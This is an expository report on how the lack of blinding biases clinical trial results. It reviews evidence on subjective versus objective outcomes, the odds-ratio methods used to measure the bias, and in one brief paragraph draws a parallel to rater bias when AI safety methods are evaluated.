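# Subjective and objective outcomes in unblinded trials, and what they imply for AI safety results

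## Blinding, kinds of outcome, and how the bias is measured

A randomised clinical trial assigns patients to treatments at random. The patients assigned to the same treatment form an arm of the trial, and the arms start out alike on average. Randomisation does not prevent bias that arises after assignment. Once patients, doctors or researchers know who is in which arm, they may behave differently, treat people differently or interpret the results differently, often without meaning to. Blinding, which some fields call masking, means keeping that knowledge from them.

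Benjamin Franklin is usually credited with the first blinded experiment, according to the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies a standard checklist for reporting trials. He blindfolded people so they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a popular eighteenth-century healing technique, and showed that it was a sham. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, better known as MetaBLIND, report that blinding became an established principle of trial method in about 1950 and that about 60% of trials use it in some form. The rest are unblinded, sometimes for lack of money or effort and sometimes because blinding is impossible, as when patients know whether they have had psychotherapy. Researchers call a trial open-label when nearly everyone in it knows which treatment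 each participant is getting.

Doctors learn as a rule of thumb that a lack of blinding distorts outcomes that depend on somebody's judgement, such as pain, but hardly affects outcomes such as death. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives roughly this rule and also cites several investigations that found no bias from a lack of blinding. Testing the rule requires specifying who is blinded, what "subjective" means, and how to measure the distortion.

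### Who can be blinded, and what each group can distort

Five groups of people could bias a trial if they know which arm a participant is in. Participants who know they are receiving the new treatment may report feeling better. They may also take it more reliably, seek out other remedies less, or be less likely to leave the trial. The doctors, nurses and therapists who care for them can influence all of these things too. Data collectors may examine one arm more often, repeat a measurement that looks abnormal, or encourage a patient more during a physical test. Outcome assessors, who decide whether a participant has had the outcome, may resolve doubtful cases in favour of one arm. Data analysts can pick the time point that looks best or find reasons to exclude patients whose results are inconvenient.

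One person often fills several of these roles, as when the treating doctor also records the outcome. The label "double blind" doesn't reliably show who was blinded. A survey of the researchers behind 200 trials published as double blind found 18 different combinations of blinded groups, and in about one in five trials the participants, carers or data collectors had not been blinded. The CONSORT guidance therefore asks trialists to name each blinded group.

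Blinding also differs from allocation concealment, though readers of trials regularly confuse the two. Concealment keeps the next assignment secret until a patient has entered the trial, so that nobody can steer a promising patient into a favoured arm. Concealment is always possible, but blinding, which starts after assignment, can fail even when trialists attempt it, because a drug's side effects may reveal who is taking it.

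The distortions fall under two headings. Performance bias arises when participants in the two arms receive different care, or behave differently, in ways that the tested treatment does not itself involve. Suppose that doctors in an open-label trial see patients on a new heart drug every month and patients on standard care twice a year, although the trial's plan calls for no such difference. The monthly visits catch complications early. Patients in the drug arm really do end up healthier, and the drug gets credit for the visits. The error can also run the other way: Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, the chapter of the Cochrane Handbook on this subject, describe participants who feel unlucky to have landed in the comparison arm and go looking for the new treatment elsewhere, which makes the two arms more alike than they should be. (Cochrane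 is an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence.)

Detection bias arises when people assess the outcome differently in the two arms. For example, a psychiatrist who knows that a patient is taking the new antidepressant may give an ambiguous answer about sleep the milder score, even though the patient is as depressed as before. When the assessor causes the distortion, researchers also call it observer bias. Detection bias can also arise without subjective judgement. In an example from Higgins and colleagues, a drug causes headaches, which lead to more brain scans, so doctors find more symptomless tumours in the drug arm even though the drug causes none. This can happen even in a placebo-controlled trial where nobody has been told which patients are taking the drug.

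The two biases are hard to separate when patients report their own outcomes. A patient who rates her own pain is the outcome assessor, even if a blinded interviewer fills in the form. If she knows which arm she is in, she may behave differently during the trial and may also describe the same pain differently. Moustgaard and colleagues therefore ran separate analyses in MetaBLIND. When a blinded observer measured the outcome, any effect of the patients' knowledge had to come through performance bias, but when patients reported the outcome themselves, the estimate mixed both biases.

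### Subjective and objective as a matter of degree

The rule of thumb depends on the words "subjective" and "objective", but researchers do not agree on what they mean. Moustgaard, Bello and colleagues (2014), in *Subjective and objective outcomes in randomized clinical trials*, reviewed 90 methodological publications that classified outcomes and found three definitions of a subjective outcome: one that depends on an assessor's judgement, one that the patient reports, and one that is a private phenomenon only the patient can assess. They also read 200 trial reports from 2012. Twelve described outcomes as "subjective" or "objective", and none of them defined the terms.

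Pain is subjective under all of these definitions, but they classify some other outcomes differently. A radiologist's reading of an X-ray takes judgement, but no patient reports it. A patient may report her own return to work, but her employer could confirm it. Two studies that both claim to compare subjective with objective outcomes may therefore be comparing different things.

In this report, an outcome is subjective if its value depends on an assessor's judgement or a patient's report, and objective if it leaves little or no room for judgement. Outcomes can also fall between these extremes. In MetaBLIND, two researchers who had not seen any trial results independently scored observer-reported outcomes from 1 to 3 by how much they depended on the observer's judgement. They classed death and certain laboratory tests separately as objective.

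| Judgement needed | Examples from MetaBLIND |
|---|---|
| Little or none (objective) | Death from any cause; automated laboratory tests that nobody can repeat |
| Low (score 1) | Heart rate; volume of air breathed out in one second; saliva dipstick for cotinine, a trace of nicotine |
| Medium (score 2) | Superficial infection of a surgical wound; return of varicose veins; failure of a tooth prosthesis |
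| High (score 3) | Hamilton depression scale; Barthel index of ability to manage daily activities; change in a global measure of cognition |

Heart rate is a number, but it is classed as a subjective outcome because someone has to take the reading and decide whether to take it again. It sits low on the scale of subjectivity. The breathing test is a clearer example, because its result depends on how hard the patient blows, and so perhaps on how warmly the person holding the instrument encourages her.

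Some outcomes that look objective depend on a clinician's judgement. A hospital admission is a matter of record, but a doctor decides whether to admit the patient, and a doctor who knows which treatment the patient is receiving and has a view of it may decide differently. For this reason, Higgins and colleagues class admissions, referrals and caesarean sections separately and regard them as usually open to influence. Composite outcomes, which count a patient as soon as any one of several events occurs, also need to be broken down into their components, because most of the events in a composite of death, heart attack and hospital admission may be admissions.

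Strictly, calling an outcome objective is a claim only about detection bias. Nobody misjudges whether a patient is dead, but if one arm received better care because the doctors knew which patients were in it, the death rates will differ. Missing data can also bias the result, and unblinded patients may leave one arm more often than the other. Higgins and colleagues give the example of an arm of 1,000 patients in which researchers followed 900 and recorded 18 deaths, a rate of 2%. If 20 of the missing 100 also died, the true rate is 3.8%, nearly double, even though the researchers made no error in the deaths they recorded.

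### Odds ratios, and ratios of odds ratios

For outcomes that either happen or do not, studies in this field mostly compare arms with an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. A training exercise from Cochrane (2022) uses two arms of ten people. In the treated arm, two people have the event and eight do not, so the odds are 2/8, or 0.25. In the control arm, five do and five do not, so the odds are 1. The odds ratio is therefore 0.25. The risks are 2/10 and 5/10, which give a risk ratio of 0.4. When events are common, an odds ratio can thus make an effect look larger than the risk ratio does.

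If the event is something unwelcome, an odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment. Researchers who study bias recode welcome events, such as recovery, so that the same direction holds everywhere. They can then compare trials that lacked blinding with trials that had it by means of the ratio of odds ratios, or ROR:

ROR = odds ratio without blinding ÷ odds ratio with blinding

If the blinded trials of a drug give an odds ratio of 0.80 and the unblinded trials give 0.60, the ROR is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. A value below 1 means that the unblinded trials made the drug look better than the blinded trials did. They would usually be described as exaggerating the odds ratio by 25%.

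That percentage is easy to misread, because a bias that sounds modest can be as large as the effects many trials are designed to detect. The drug cut the odds of the event by 20% in the blinded trials and by 40% in the unblinded trials, so the apparent benefit doubled. The same ROR would make a drug with no effect, whose correct odds ratio is 1, appear to cut the odds by 25%.

Analysts work with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. The logarithm of 0.60 is −0.51 and the logarithm of 0.80 is −0.22. The difference, −0.29, is the logarithm of 0.75.

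Depression scores and pain ratings have no event to count. Trials also use different scales for the same thing, so a difference of three points in one trial may not mean the same in another. *When continuous outcomes are measured using different scales* (Murad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways to deal with this. Studies of blinding repeatedly use one of them, the standardised mean difference, which divides the difference between the two arms' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If treated patients average 12 points on a depression scale and controls average 15, with a standard deviation of 6, the standardised mean difference is −0.5. When higher scores are worse, a negative value favours the treatment.

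The bias is then the standardised mean difference without blinding minus the one with it. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016), a systematic review of earlier studies of bias, converted such differences to log RORs by multiplying them by π/√3, about 1.814. The conversion assumes that scores follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, and it equates an ROR of 0.75 with a shift of about 0.16 standard deviations.

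Researchers compare blinded and unblinded results in two ways. The first is a meta-epidemiological study, which takes many meta-analyses (each pooling the trials on one clinical question), compares the blinded with the unblinded trials in each, and averages the differences. This method can draw on hundreds of trials, but unblinded trials also tend to differ from blinded ones in other ways, such as size or how well they conceal treatment allocation, and these differences may explain the gap. The second is a within-trial comparison, which avoids most of this problem by comparing blinded and unblinded conditions in the same trial, for example by having a blinded and an unblinded assessor score the same patients. Few trials do this, and those that do may be unusual.

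### What would show that the kind of outcome matters

The rule of thumb is that missing blinding biases subjective outcomes more than objective ones. In statistical terms, outcome type is a moderator, a variable on which the size of an effect depends, and the effect here is the bias from missing blinding. To support the rule, the ROR for subjective outcomes has to differ from the ROR for objective outcomes by more than chance would explain.

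Testing for a statistically significant bias in each kind of outcome separately is a common shortcut, but it doesn't show whether the bias differs between them. In an invented example, the ROR for subjective outcomes is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.60 to 0.94. That interval excludes 1, so the bias is significant. The ROR for objective outcomes is 0.85, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.09, which includes 1, so that bias is not significant. These results don't show that missing blinding matters only for subjective outcomes. Dividing the first ROR by the second gives 0.88, and if the two come from separate sets of trials, the interval for that ratio runs from about 0.63 to 1.24. The data are therefore compatible with a bias that is much worse for subjective outcomes, equal for both, or somewhat worse for objective ones.

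The ratio has a wider interval than either ROR because it combines the uncertainty of both. So a collection of trials large enough to detect a bias may well be too small to show that the bias depends on the outcome. In MetaBLIND, which found no average effect of blinding, Moustgaard and colleagues tested for this dependence directly by entering the three levels of subjectivity into a single statistical model.

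Even a clear difference between two RORs would leave some doubt about its cause, since nobody assigns outcomes to trials at random. Trials that measure depression differ from trials that count deaths in their treatments, size and funding. Earlier meta-epidemiological studies found that the apparent effect of poor allocation concealment varied with the type of outcome. In theory it should bias all outcomes equally, because it acts before anyone measures them. Moustgaard and colleagues take this discrepancy as a reason to suspect confounding in the method, and the same suspicion must apply to the method's results on blinding.

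The same question comes up when developers test an AI safety method, such as a training procedure meant to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. The model's answers may be scored by a human rater or by a model judge, which is a language model that scores other models' outputs. Either could learn which answers came from the new procedure and score them more generously. A program that checks whether an attack succeeded uses no judgement when scoring, so it is close to the "automated test" that Higgins and colleagues list beside death from any cause. Its results would still be misleading if the people running the comparison had given one model more time or better tools.

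## Trials that measured the same outcome with and without blinding

Researchers usually record each patient's outcome only once, so nobody can tell afterwards how a lack of blinding affected the result. A well-known exception is a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis. Two neurologists examined each patient at each assessment, and only one of them knew which treatment the patient was getting.

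*The Canadian cooperative trial of cyclophosphamide and plasma exchange* (Canadian Cooperative Multiple Sclerosis Study Group, 1991) reported on 168 patients at nine university centres, all of whom had become clearly more disabled in the previous year. One arm received intravenous cyclophosphamide, which suppresses the immune system, and the steroid prednisone. A second arm received cyclophosphamide, prednisone and weekly plasma exchange, which removes and replaces the liquid part of the blood. The third arm received placebo medicines and sham plasma exchange.

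The neurologists scored disability on the expanded disability status scale, which runs from 0 (a normal examination) to 10 (death from the disease). The study group counted a treatment as failed if the blinded neurologist's score worsened by at least one point at two six-monthly assessments in a row. Neither treatment beat placebo on that measure. *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001; first published in 1994) also examined the scores from the neurologists who knew the treatments, and found a statistically significant benefit for plasma exchange.

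| Arm | Patients | Treatment failures, blinded neurologist | Average worsening at the last assessment | Benefit over placebo, unblinded neurologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intravenous cyclophosphamide | 55 | 19 (35%) | 0.81 | None |
| Plasma exchange | 57 | 18 (32%) | 0.69 | At 6, 12 and 24 months |
| Placebo and sham exchange | 56 | 16 (29%) | 0.69 | – |

Noseworthy and colleagues concluded that blinding had saved the trial from a false positive. Later writers on blinding have often cited the result, but it is weaker evidence than this suggests. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues objected that the discrepancy appeared for only one of the two treatments and not consistently over time. The neurologists examined patients every six months, but the 18-month assessment is not among the significant results. If knowing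 the treatment biased the neurologists' ratings, it is odd that they favoured plasma exchange and not cyclophosphamide, though they may have expected more from the more elaborate procedure.

The blinded neurologists' scores also slightly favoured plasma exchange between 12 and 24 months, before the trend faded. So the two sets of scores may have differed less than the words "significant" and "not significant" suggest. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated the difference directly, using the share of patients who had worsened by at least one point at 12 months. The ROR was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 1.61, which is compatible with a large bias in favour of treatment, no bias, or a large bias against treatment. Reclassifying two of the 140 patients in this analysis would have removed the difference. However, their method made a bias harder to find here, because they merged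 the two treated arms of any three-arm trial, which dilutes any bias in the plasma exchange arm.

### Reviews of trials with two sets of assessors

Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for every randomised trial in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, and found 25. Only six had published usable results from both sets of assessors. The reviewers wrote to the trialists and searched US Food and Drug Administration files, which brought the number of trials with usable results to 21, covering 4,391 patients.

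They excluded trials in which one assessor could see the other's verdict, and trials in which a blinded committee checked events that unblinded doctors had reported. Such a committee often knows what the doctor concluded, and it may never see the patients for whom the doctor reported no events.

Most of the remaining trials tested surgery or another procedure. In a trial of honey dressings for leg ulcers, nurses who knew which dressing was used inspected each ulcer in person, and a blinded reviewer judged a photograph of it. In two trials of laser surgery for angina, a cardiologist who knew which treatment the patient had received graded the patient's chest pain after an interview, and a blinded cardiologist graded it from an interview that an assistant conducted. In three fracture trials, a clinician and a blinded radiologist each decided from X-rays whether the bone had joined.

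The unblinded assessors produced the more favourable odds ratio in 15 of the 21 trials. The pooled ROR was 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96), which the reviewers describe as a 36% exaggeration. The exaggeration was 22% when calculated with risk ratios instead of odds ratios. The ROR was 0.76 (0.61 to 0.94) in the 12 trials where the reviewers could match the two assessments of each patient, which let them calculate the uncertainty properly. That estimate is closer to 1 and more precise, so 0.64 may somewhat overstate the exaggeration.

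In 2013 the same group published a similar comparison for outcomes scored on scales, such as the severity of an illness. Sixteen trials with 2,854 patients had usable data. Unblinded assessors made the treatments look better by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40). The blinded assessors had found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, so the bias exaggerated the benefit by 68% (14% to 230%). That percentage depends heavily on how well the treatments work. The same bias would exaggerate a large benefit of 0.8 standard deviations by 29% and more than double a small benefit of 0.2.

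With Page and colleagues' conversion factor, a shift of 0.23 standard deviations corresponds to an ROR of about 0.66, almost the same as the 0.64 for yes-or-no outcomes. The match suggests the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the group used one literature search for both reviews and some trials appear in both.

Some trials measure the time until an event, such as the progression of a disease. They compare arms with a hazard ratio, which is the rate of events in one arm divided by the rate in the other. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) examined such trials that had both blinded and unblinded assessors. On average, the hazard ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.73 times the one from blinded assessors (0.57 to 0.93). The paper set apart a group of atypical trials in which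 the unblinded assessors favoured the control treatment by a comparable amount.

One trial in the 2012 review shows how bias can run against the experimental treatment. It compared the established intravenous form of a drug with an experimental tablet that the body converts into the same drug, in patients with a viral infection of the retina. The unblinded clinicians recorded much worse results for the tablet than the blinded evaluator did, presumably because they trusted the infusion more. Reversing the sign of the bias in this one trial changes the pooled ROR from 0.64 to 0.57. The reversal is appropriate for estimating how far an unblinded assessor's hopes can move a result, but not for estimating how far the experimental arm's results are typically inflated. Hróbjartsson and colleagues left the sign as it was in their main analysis.

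A later search, which ran to 2024, brought the total to 66 trials with yes-or-no outcomes or scales. Of these, 43 trials with 7,055 patients had data that could be used directly in the main analysis. The pooled ROR was 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92). With twice as many trials, the estimate is slightly closer to 1, but the average bias remains.

### What else could separate the two assessors

*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later synthesis, rates the certainty of the within-trial evidence on assessors as moderate and that of the evidence from comparisons between trials as low. But the two assessors in a trial often differed in more than whether they knew the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues listed five such differences in advance, including the timing of the assessment, the assessor's profession and the method of examination. Each of the 21 trials had at least one of these differences.

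The method of examination seems the most worrying. In 16 trials the blinded and unblinded assessors used different procedures, typically with the blinded assessor reviewing a photograph and the unblinded assessor doing a live inspection. A photograph shows less, so the blinded assessor may make more mistakes. If those mistakes are random and equally common in both arms, they make the arms look more alike and push the odds ratio towards 1. If the treatment works, the live inspection will then show a larger benefit than the photograph, and the ROR will fall below 1, even if the unblinded assessor has no bias.

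The data can't rule this out. In the five trials where both assessors used the same procedure, the ROR was 0.72, not far from the 0.61 in the other 16, but its interval runs from 0.27 to 1.92. In six trials the reviewers suspected that blinding had failed. The two assessors should agree more closely in such trials, which would bring the ROR nearer to 1, but it was 0.40 (0.24 to 0.68), compared with 0.81 (0.50 to 1.33) where blinding had probably worked. Subgroups this small vary a lot by chance, but the pattern is the opposite of what blinding alone would produce. This gives some reason to think that other differences between the assessors contributed to the average.

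### How a few patients produce the bias

Across the trials in the 2012 data, the blinded assessors counted 1,335 treatment failures, such as unhealed wounds, and the unblinded assessors counted 984. The unblinded assessors were more lenient with both the treated and the control patients, but especially with the treated patients.

| | Failures, blinded assessors | Failures, unblinded assessors | Difference |
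|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 649 | 421 | 35% fewer |
| Control patients | 686 | 563 | 18% fewer |

The bias comes from unblinded assessors overlooking a larger share of failures in the treated group (35%) than in the control group (18%). If they had overlooked 18% in both groups, the risk ratio would have stayed the same. They counted 65% of the failures in the treated group and 82% in the control group, which multiplied the risk ratio by 65/82, or 0.79. This is very close to the 0.78 that Hróbjartsson and colleagues got by pooling the ratios of risk ratios from each trial. Adding up counts across different trials is crude, so the agreement is weak evidence, but it suggests that uneven leniency accounts for the average bias.

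The assessors also disagreed more often about treated patients than about controls (28% versus 16% in the typical trial with data on individual patients). Knowing that a patient had the new treatment seems to affect an assessor's judgement more than knowing that they had the old one. This would make sense if assessors hope the new treatment will work and see the controls only as patients who did not get it.

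A few misclassified patients can be enough to make a trial's unblinded result differ from its blinded one. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated how many patients they would have to reclassify in each trial to make the two results match. The median was 2.5 patients, or 3% of those assessed, and the range was 0% to 28%.

A hypothetical trial shows why the number is so small. There are 100 patients in each arm, and blinded assessors find 30 failures in each, so the odds ratio is 1 and the treatment has no effect. Unblinded assessors agree about everyone except six treated patients, whose wounds they call healed, so they count 24 failures in the treated arm and 30 in the control arm. The odds of failure are then 24/76 and 30/70, which gives an odds ratio of 0.74. Six changed verdicts out of 200 make a useless treatment appear to cut the odds of failure by a quarter. The result depends on the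 difference between the two counts of failures, and a few patients make up a large part of that difference.

### Why agreement between assessors is no safeguard

In the invented trial the two sets of assessors agree about 194 of 200 patients, or 97%, which most trialists would be very pleased with. If the assessors instead disagreed about 20 patients in each arm, with the unblinded assessor stricter about ten of them and more lenient about the other ten, agreement would drop to 80%. But both arms would still have 30 failures, the odds ratio would still be 1, and there would be no bias. Bias depends on the direction of the disagreements and the arm in which they occur, and a measure of agreement takes account of neither.

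Real trials show that observer bias can be substantial even when assessors are fairly consistent. In the 2012 review, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the typical trial, but the treatment effects still differed substantially. Among the trials that used scales, the one with the largest observer bias used a scale with a published intraclass correlation of 0.87, where 1 means that different assessors score the same patients with perfect consistency. Researchers who validate a scale generally test whether trained people apply it in the same way, usually without telling them which patients have received a promising new treatment.

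Training unblinded assessors to score more consistently is a poor substitute for blinding them, because two assessors who hope for the same result can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Requiring them to reach a joint verdict may or may not help. The 2012 review includes only one trial in which unblinded assessors worked by consensus. Two nurses inspected each leg ulcer in a trial of maggot therapy, and the results showed no bias (ROR 1.06). Hróbjartsson and colleagues say that this could be due to chance or some other feature of the trial, and one trial is not enough to tell.

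Some trialists have a blinded assessor check a sample of the patients and, if the blinded and unblinded assessments agree well, leave the rest unblinded. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against this. If misclassifying 3% of patients is enough to distort a trial, a sample of 50 might contain only one or two misclassified patients, and nobody could distinguish these errors from ordinary disagreement between assessors.

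### Patients who know their own treatment

These comparisons don't measure the effect of patients knowing which treatment they received. Patients in the multiple sclerosis trial were supposed to be blinded, but some guessed their treatment correctly. Noseworthy and colleagues compared these patients with the others in the plasma exchange and placebo arms, and found no significant difference in how long it took for treatment to fail or in how many improved or worsened. The scores still came from a neurologist's examination, which is less open to influence from a patient's hopes than a questionnaire about pain.

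*Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?* reanalysed 98 participants from a trial of spinal manipulation for chronic low back pain and found markedly larger treatment effects among those it classed as unblinded. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because nobody had randomised the participants to know or not to know their treatment, and their guesses varied with how they had responded to it. Patients may conclude that the manipulation was real if their back feels better and that it was a sham if their back still hurts. Those who guess correctly will then be mostly treated patients who improved and sham patients who didn't. Comparing these two groups would show a large effect even if the treatment did nothing.

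To avoid this problem, researchers have to randomise who is blinded. A few trials have in effect done this by including both a blinded and an unblinded comparison. In the usual form, described by Page and colleagues, the blinded part compares a treatment with a placebo and the unblinded part compares the same treatment with no treatment. Hróbjartsson and another set of co-authors reviewed 12 such trials in 2014. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, an overview of the subject, they found that unblinded patients' own reports exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations, and by more in trials of invasive procedures.

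This is more than twice the 0.23 for unblinded assessors, but the two figures measure different things. In an invented example, pain falls by 20 points with real acupuncture, by 15 with a sham version and by 8 with no treatment. The blinded comparison gives acupuncture a benefit of 5 points, and the unblinded one gives it 12. The gap of 7 points is the difference between the sham and no treatment. Part of it may be false reports from patients who want to please the acupuncturist or who are annoyed at being left out. Another part may be real relief, from an hour of rest and attention or from the expectation of feeling better. That relief biases the result if the trial is supposed to test the needles, but it may not if a patient only wants to know whether to book a course of acupuncture.

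The 12 trials also came largely from complementary medicine, so 0.56 is probably towards the high end of the effect of not blinding patients in medicine as a whole. People who volunteer for an acupuncture trial may hope for a lot from acupuncture, and those assigned to nothing know what they have missed. Someone in a trial comparing two similar blood pressure tablets has less to hope for or resent. Control patients' disappointment also shows up outside the questionnaires. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports, from the same line of research, that control patients drop out more often than treated patients when they know their assignment, a pattern that well-designed blinded trials do not usually show.

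### Whether more subjective outcomes showed more bias

The reviews of assessors directly test the rule that bias from missing blinding depends on how subjective the outcome is. Two of the reviewers scored each outcome from 1 to 5 by how much judgement it required. They worked from copies of the trial reports in which a colleague had blanked out the comparison between blinded and unblinded assessors, so the size of the bias could not influence their scores.

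At first sight the results favour the rule, because in both reviews the bias was statistically significant for clearly subjective outcomes and close to zero for moderately subjective ones. Among yes-or-no outcomes, the clearly subjective ones (scores of 4 or 5) had an ROR of 0.55 (0.32 to 0.95), and the five moderately subjective ones (2 or 3) had an ROR of 0.93 (0.56 to 1.54). Among scales, the bias was 0.29 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.50) in 13 trials with clearly subjective outcomes and 0.04 (from 0.32 in favour of treatment to 0.25 against it) in three trials with moderately subjective ones.

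The direct comparison between the groups is much less clear. The ratio of 0.55 to 0.93 is 0.59, with an interval from about 0.28 to 1.24. For the scales, the groups differ by 0.25 standard deviations, with an interval from about 0.60 in the expected direction to 0.10 in the other. Hróbjartsson and colleagues used regression to fit a line relating the size of the bias to the subjectivity score across all the trials. The line sloped the expected way in both reviews. If subjectivity made no difference, a slope at least that steep would turn up by chance 27% of the time for yes-or-no outcomes and 29% for scales.

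These tests included so few trials of moderately subjective outcomes that they could easily have missed a real relation. Two slopes in the expected direction are some evidence of a relation, though weaker than two independent results would be, because the reviews overlap so much. The regression on the larger collection of 43 trials did not detect a relation (P=0.53). Thirty of the 43 outcomes were again highly subjective, so this test had much the same lack of contrast as the earlier ones, but it does make a very strong relation within this range less plausible.

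Neither of the other two characteristics that the reviewers scored was significantly associated with bias in any of the three analyses. The first was how involved the unblinded assessor was in the trial, a rough guide to how much the assessor wanted the treatment to succeed. The second was how far an unblinded patient could influence the outcome, for example in an interview. The subgroup results suggest a link with industry funding instead. In the 2012 review, the ROR was 0.51 (0.26 to 0.97) in industry-funded trials and 0.88 (0.60 to 1.29) in the rest. The larger collection also showed a pronounced bias in industry-funded trials, with an ROR of 0.57 (0.37 to 0.88). The 2012 figures are weak evidence of a difference, as the ones on subjectivity were, because their intervals overlap widely.

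A plausible reading is that the bias depends on both the subjectivity of the outcome and the assessor's wishes. An outcome that takes judgement gives the assessor room to err, and the assessor's hopes or fears determine whether the error favours the treatment, favours the control or doesn't occur. Some conscientious assessors may even lean against the new treatment for fear of favouring it. If this is right, subjectivity alone should predict the size of the bias only loosely, because an indifferent assessor would show no bias even on a highly subjective outcome. It also explains why Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their average as a correction factor. A trial with a committed assessor is likely to have a bias well above the average, and nobody can safely predict its size or direction from the outcome type.

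All of this evidence concerns outcomes that are subjective to some degree. Neither of the first two reviews included a clearly objective outcome, and reviews of this design are unlikely to, because trialists use a second assessor when they think two people might judge an outcome differently. They have little reason to ask a second, blinded doctor whether a patient has died. Even if they did, the comparison would miss performance bias, because both assessors would record the effects of any difference in care. The part of the rule about death and other objective outcomes therefore has to rest on comparisons between different trials.

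## The comparisons across trials that produced the rule

Much of the evidence that objective outcomes resist bias comes from Wood, Egger and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical evidence of bias in treatment effect estimates in controlled trials*. Several meta-epidemiological studies had found that unblinded trials exaggerate treatment effects, but others had not, and Wood and colleagues suspected that the answer depended on what the trials measured. Balk and colleagues, who had found no exaggeration, took their largest group of meta-analyses from heart disease and chose them because they counted deaths from any cause. If a lack of blinding doesn't affect death rates, their study was unlikely to find much exaggeration.

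Wood and colleagues merged the data from three earlier studies. One covered trials in pregnancy and childbirth, another covered reviews with at least one trial of 1,000 or more participants, and the third covered Cochrane reviews on many subjects. After removing duplicates, they had 146 meta-analyses containing 1,346 trials.

### How Wood and colleagues sorted and compared the trials

Wood and colleagues counted a trial as blinded if its report called it double blind and described an adequate method, such as identical tablets, or if the outcome assessor was blinded. They counted every other trial as unblinded, including those whose reports didn't mention blinding. In practice, they counted many trials as blinded only because the reports used the term "double blind". They thought that more accurate information might have shown an even clearer pattern, which is reasonable, because randomly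 misclassifying trials makes the two groups look more alike.

The researchers classified the outcomes before looking at any results. The objective group contained death from any cause, laboratory measurements, preterm birth, and caesarean or instrumental deliveries, though they acknowledged that these types of delivery depend on doctors' decisions. The subjective group contained patients' reports, diagnoses that rest on a physician's assessment, composite outcomes, and withdrawals from the trial. When trials in one meta-analysis had measured the outcome in different ways, the researchers classified them all by the most subjective method. For example, some quit-smoking trials measured carbon monoxide in the breath and others asked people whether they smoked, so all of them went into the subjective group.

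Each group therefore includes some outcomes that fit better in the other. If the rule of thumb is right, the caesarean sections added some bias to the objective group and the breath tests diluted the bias in the subjective group. Both errors would make the difference between the groups smaller, so they can't explain why Wood and colleagues found one.

Their regression model compared blinded with unblinded trials only within the same meta-analysis. Surgical trials may be harder to blind than drug trials and more likely to show large effects, but this can't distort the result because the model never compares a surgical trial with a painkiller trial. Differences among trials of the same painkiller can still distort it. Meta-analyses in which all or none of the trials were blinded contributed nothing to the comparison, which left 76 meta-analyses with 746 trials, 432 of them blinded.

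Wood and colleagues ran the same analysis for allocation concealment, comparing trials that adequately hid the next assignment with trials that did not, or that did not report their method.

| Outcome | ROR for lack of blinding | ROR for poor or unclear allocation concealment |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.04) | 0.83 (0.74 to 0.93) |
| Subjective | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.93) | 0.69 (0.59 to 0.82) |
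| Objective, including deaths | 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10) | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Death from any cause | 1.04 (0.95 to 1.14) | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.14) |

Unblinded trials exaggerated the odds ratio by 25% for subjective outcomes and apparently not at all for objective ones. The figure for all outcomes, 0.93, averages the two, so it depends on how many trials of each kind a collection contains. This could explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Whether the treatment was a drug or something else made no detectable difference to the exaggeration (P=0.66).

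### Whether the two ratios differ

The confidence intervals of the two RORs overlap very slightly, since the one for subjective outcomes ends at 0.93 and the one for objective outcomes starts at 0.92. Two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little, so a direct comparison of the RORs is still needed.

The published figures are enough to test whether the RORs for subjective and objective outcomes differ. The logarithms of the two RORs, 0.75 for subjective outcomes and 1.01 for objective ones, are −0.288 and 0.010, a difference of −0.298. Dividing the width of each 95% interval on the log scale by 3.92 gives standard errors of 0.108 for subjective outcomes and 0.046 for objective ones. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.117. Converting the difference back from logarithms shows that the ROR for subjective outcomes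 is 0.74 times the ROR for objective outcomes, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.93. If outcome type had no effect on the ROR, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.1% of the time. Wood and colleagues reported almost the same figure (P=0.010) from a test in their regression model.

So in these data outcome type does appear to be a moderator, which the within-trial reviews of assessors had too little contrast to show. The size of the difference is much less certain, since the interval runs from a trivial 7% to 41%. The estimate for objective outcomes is fairly precise and makes an average exaggeration of more than 8% unlikely, which is better evidence that these outcomes are safe than a nonsignificant result alone would be. Wood and colleagues advised trialists who cannot blind a trial to include at least one objective outcome, even if they care most about a subjective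 one.

### The enlarged analysis

Savović, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates*, repeated the analysis on a larger scale in the BRANDO project (Bias in Randomised and Observational studies). They combined seven meta-epidemiological studies, and their main data set had 234 meta-analyses with 1,973 trials. The seven studies included the three that Wood and colleagues had used, so BRANDO extends the earlier analysis but doesn't test it independently. Researchers later assembled other large collections, such as ROBES, described in *A new large-scale meta-epidemiological study on bias in randomized trials* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2015).

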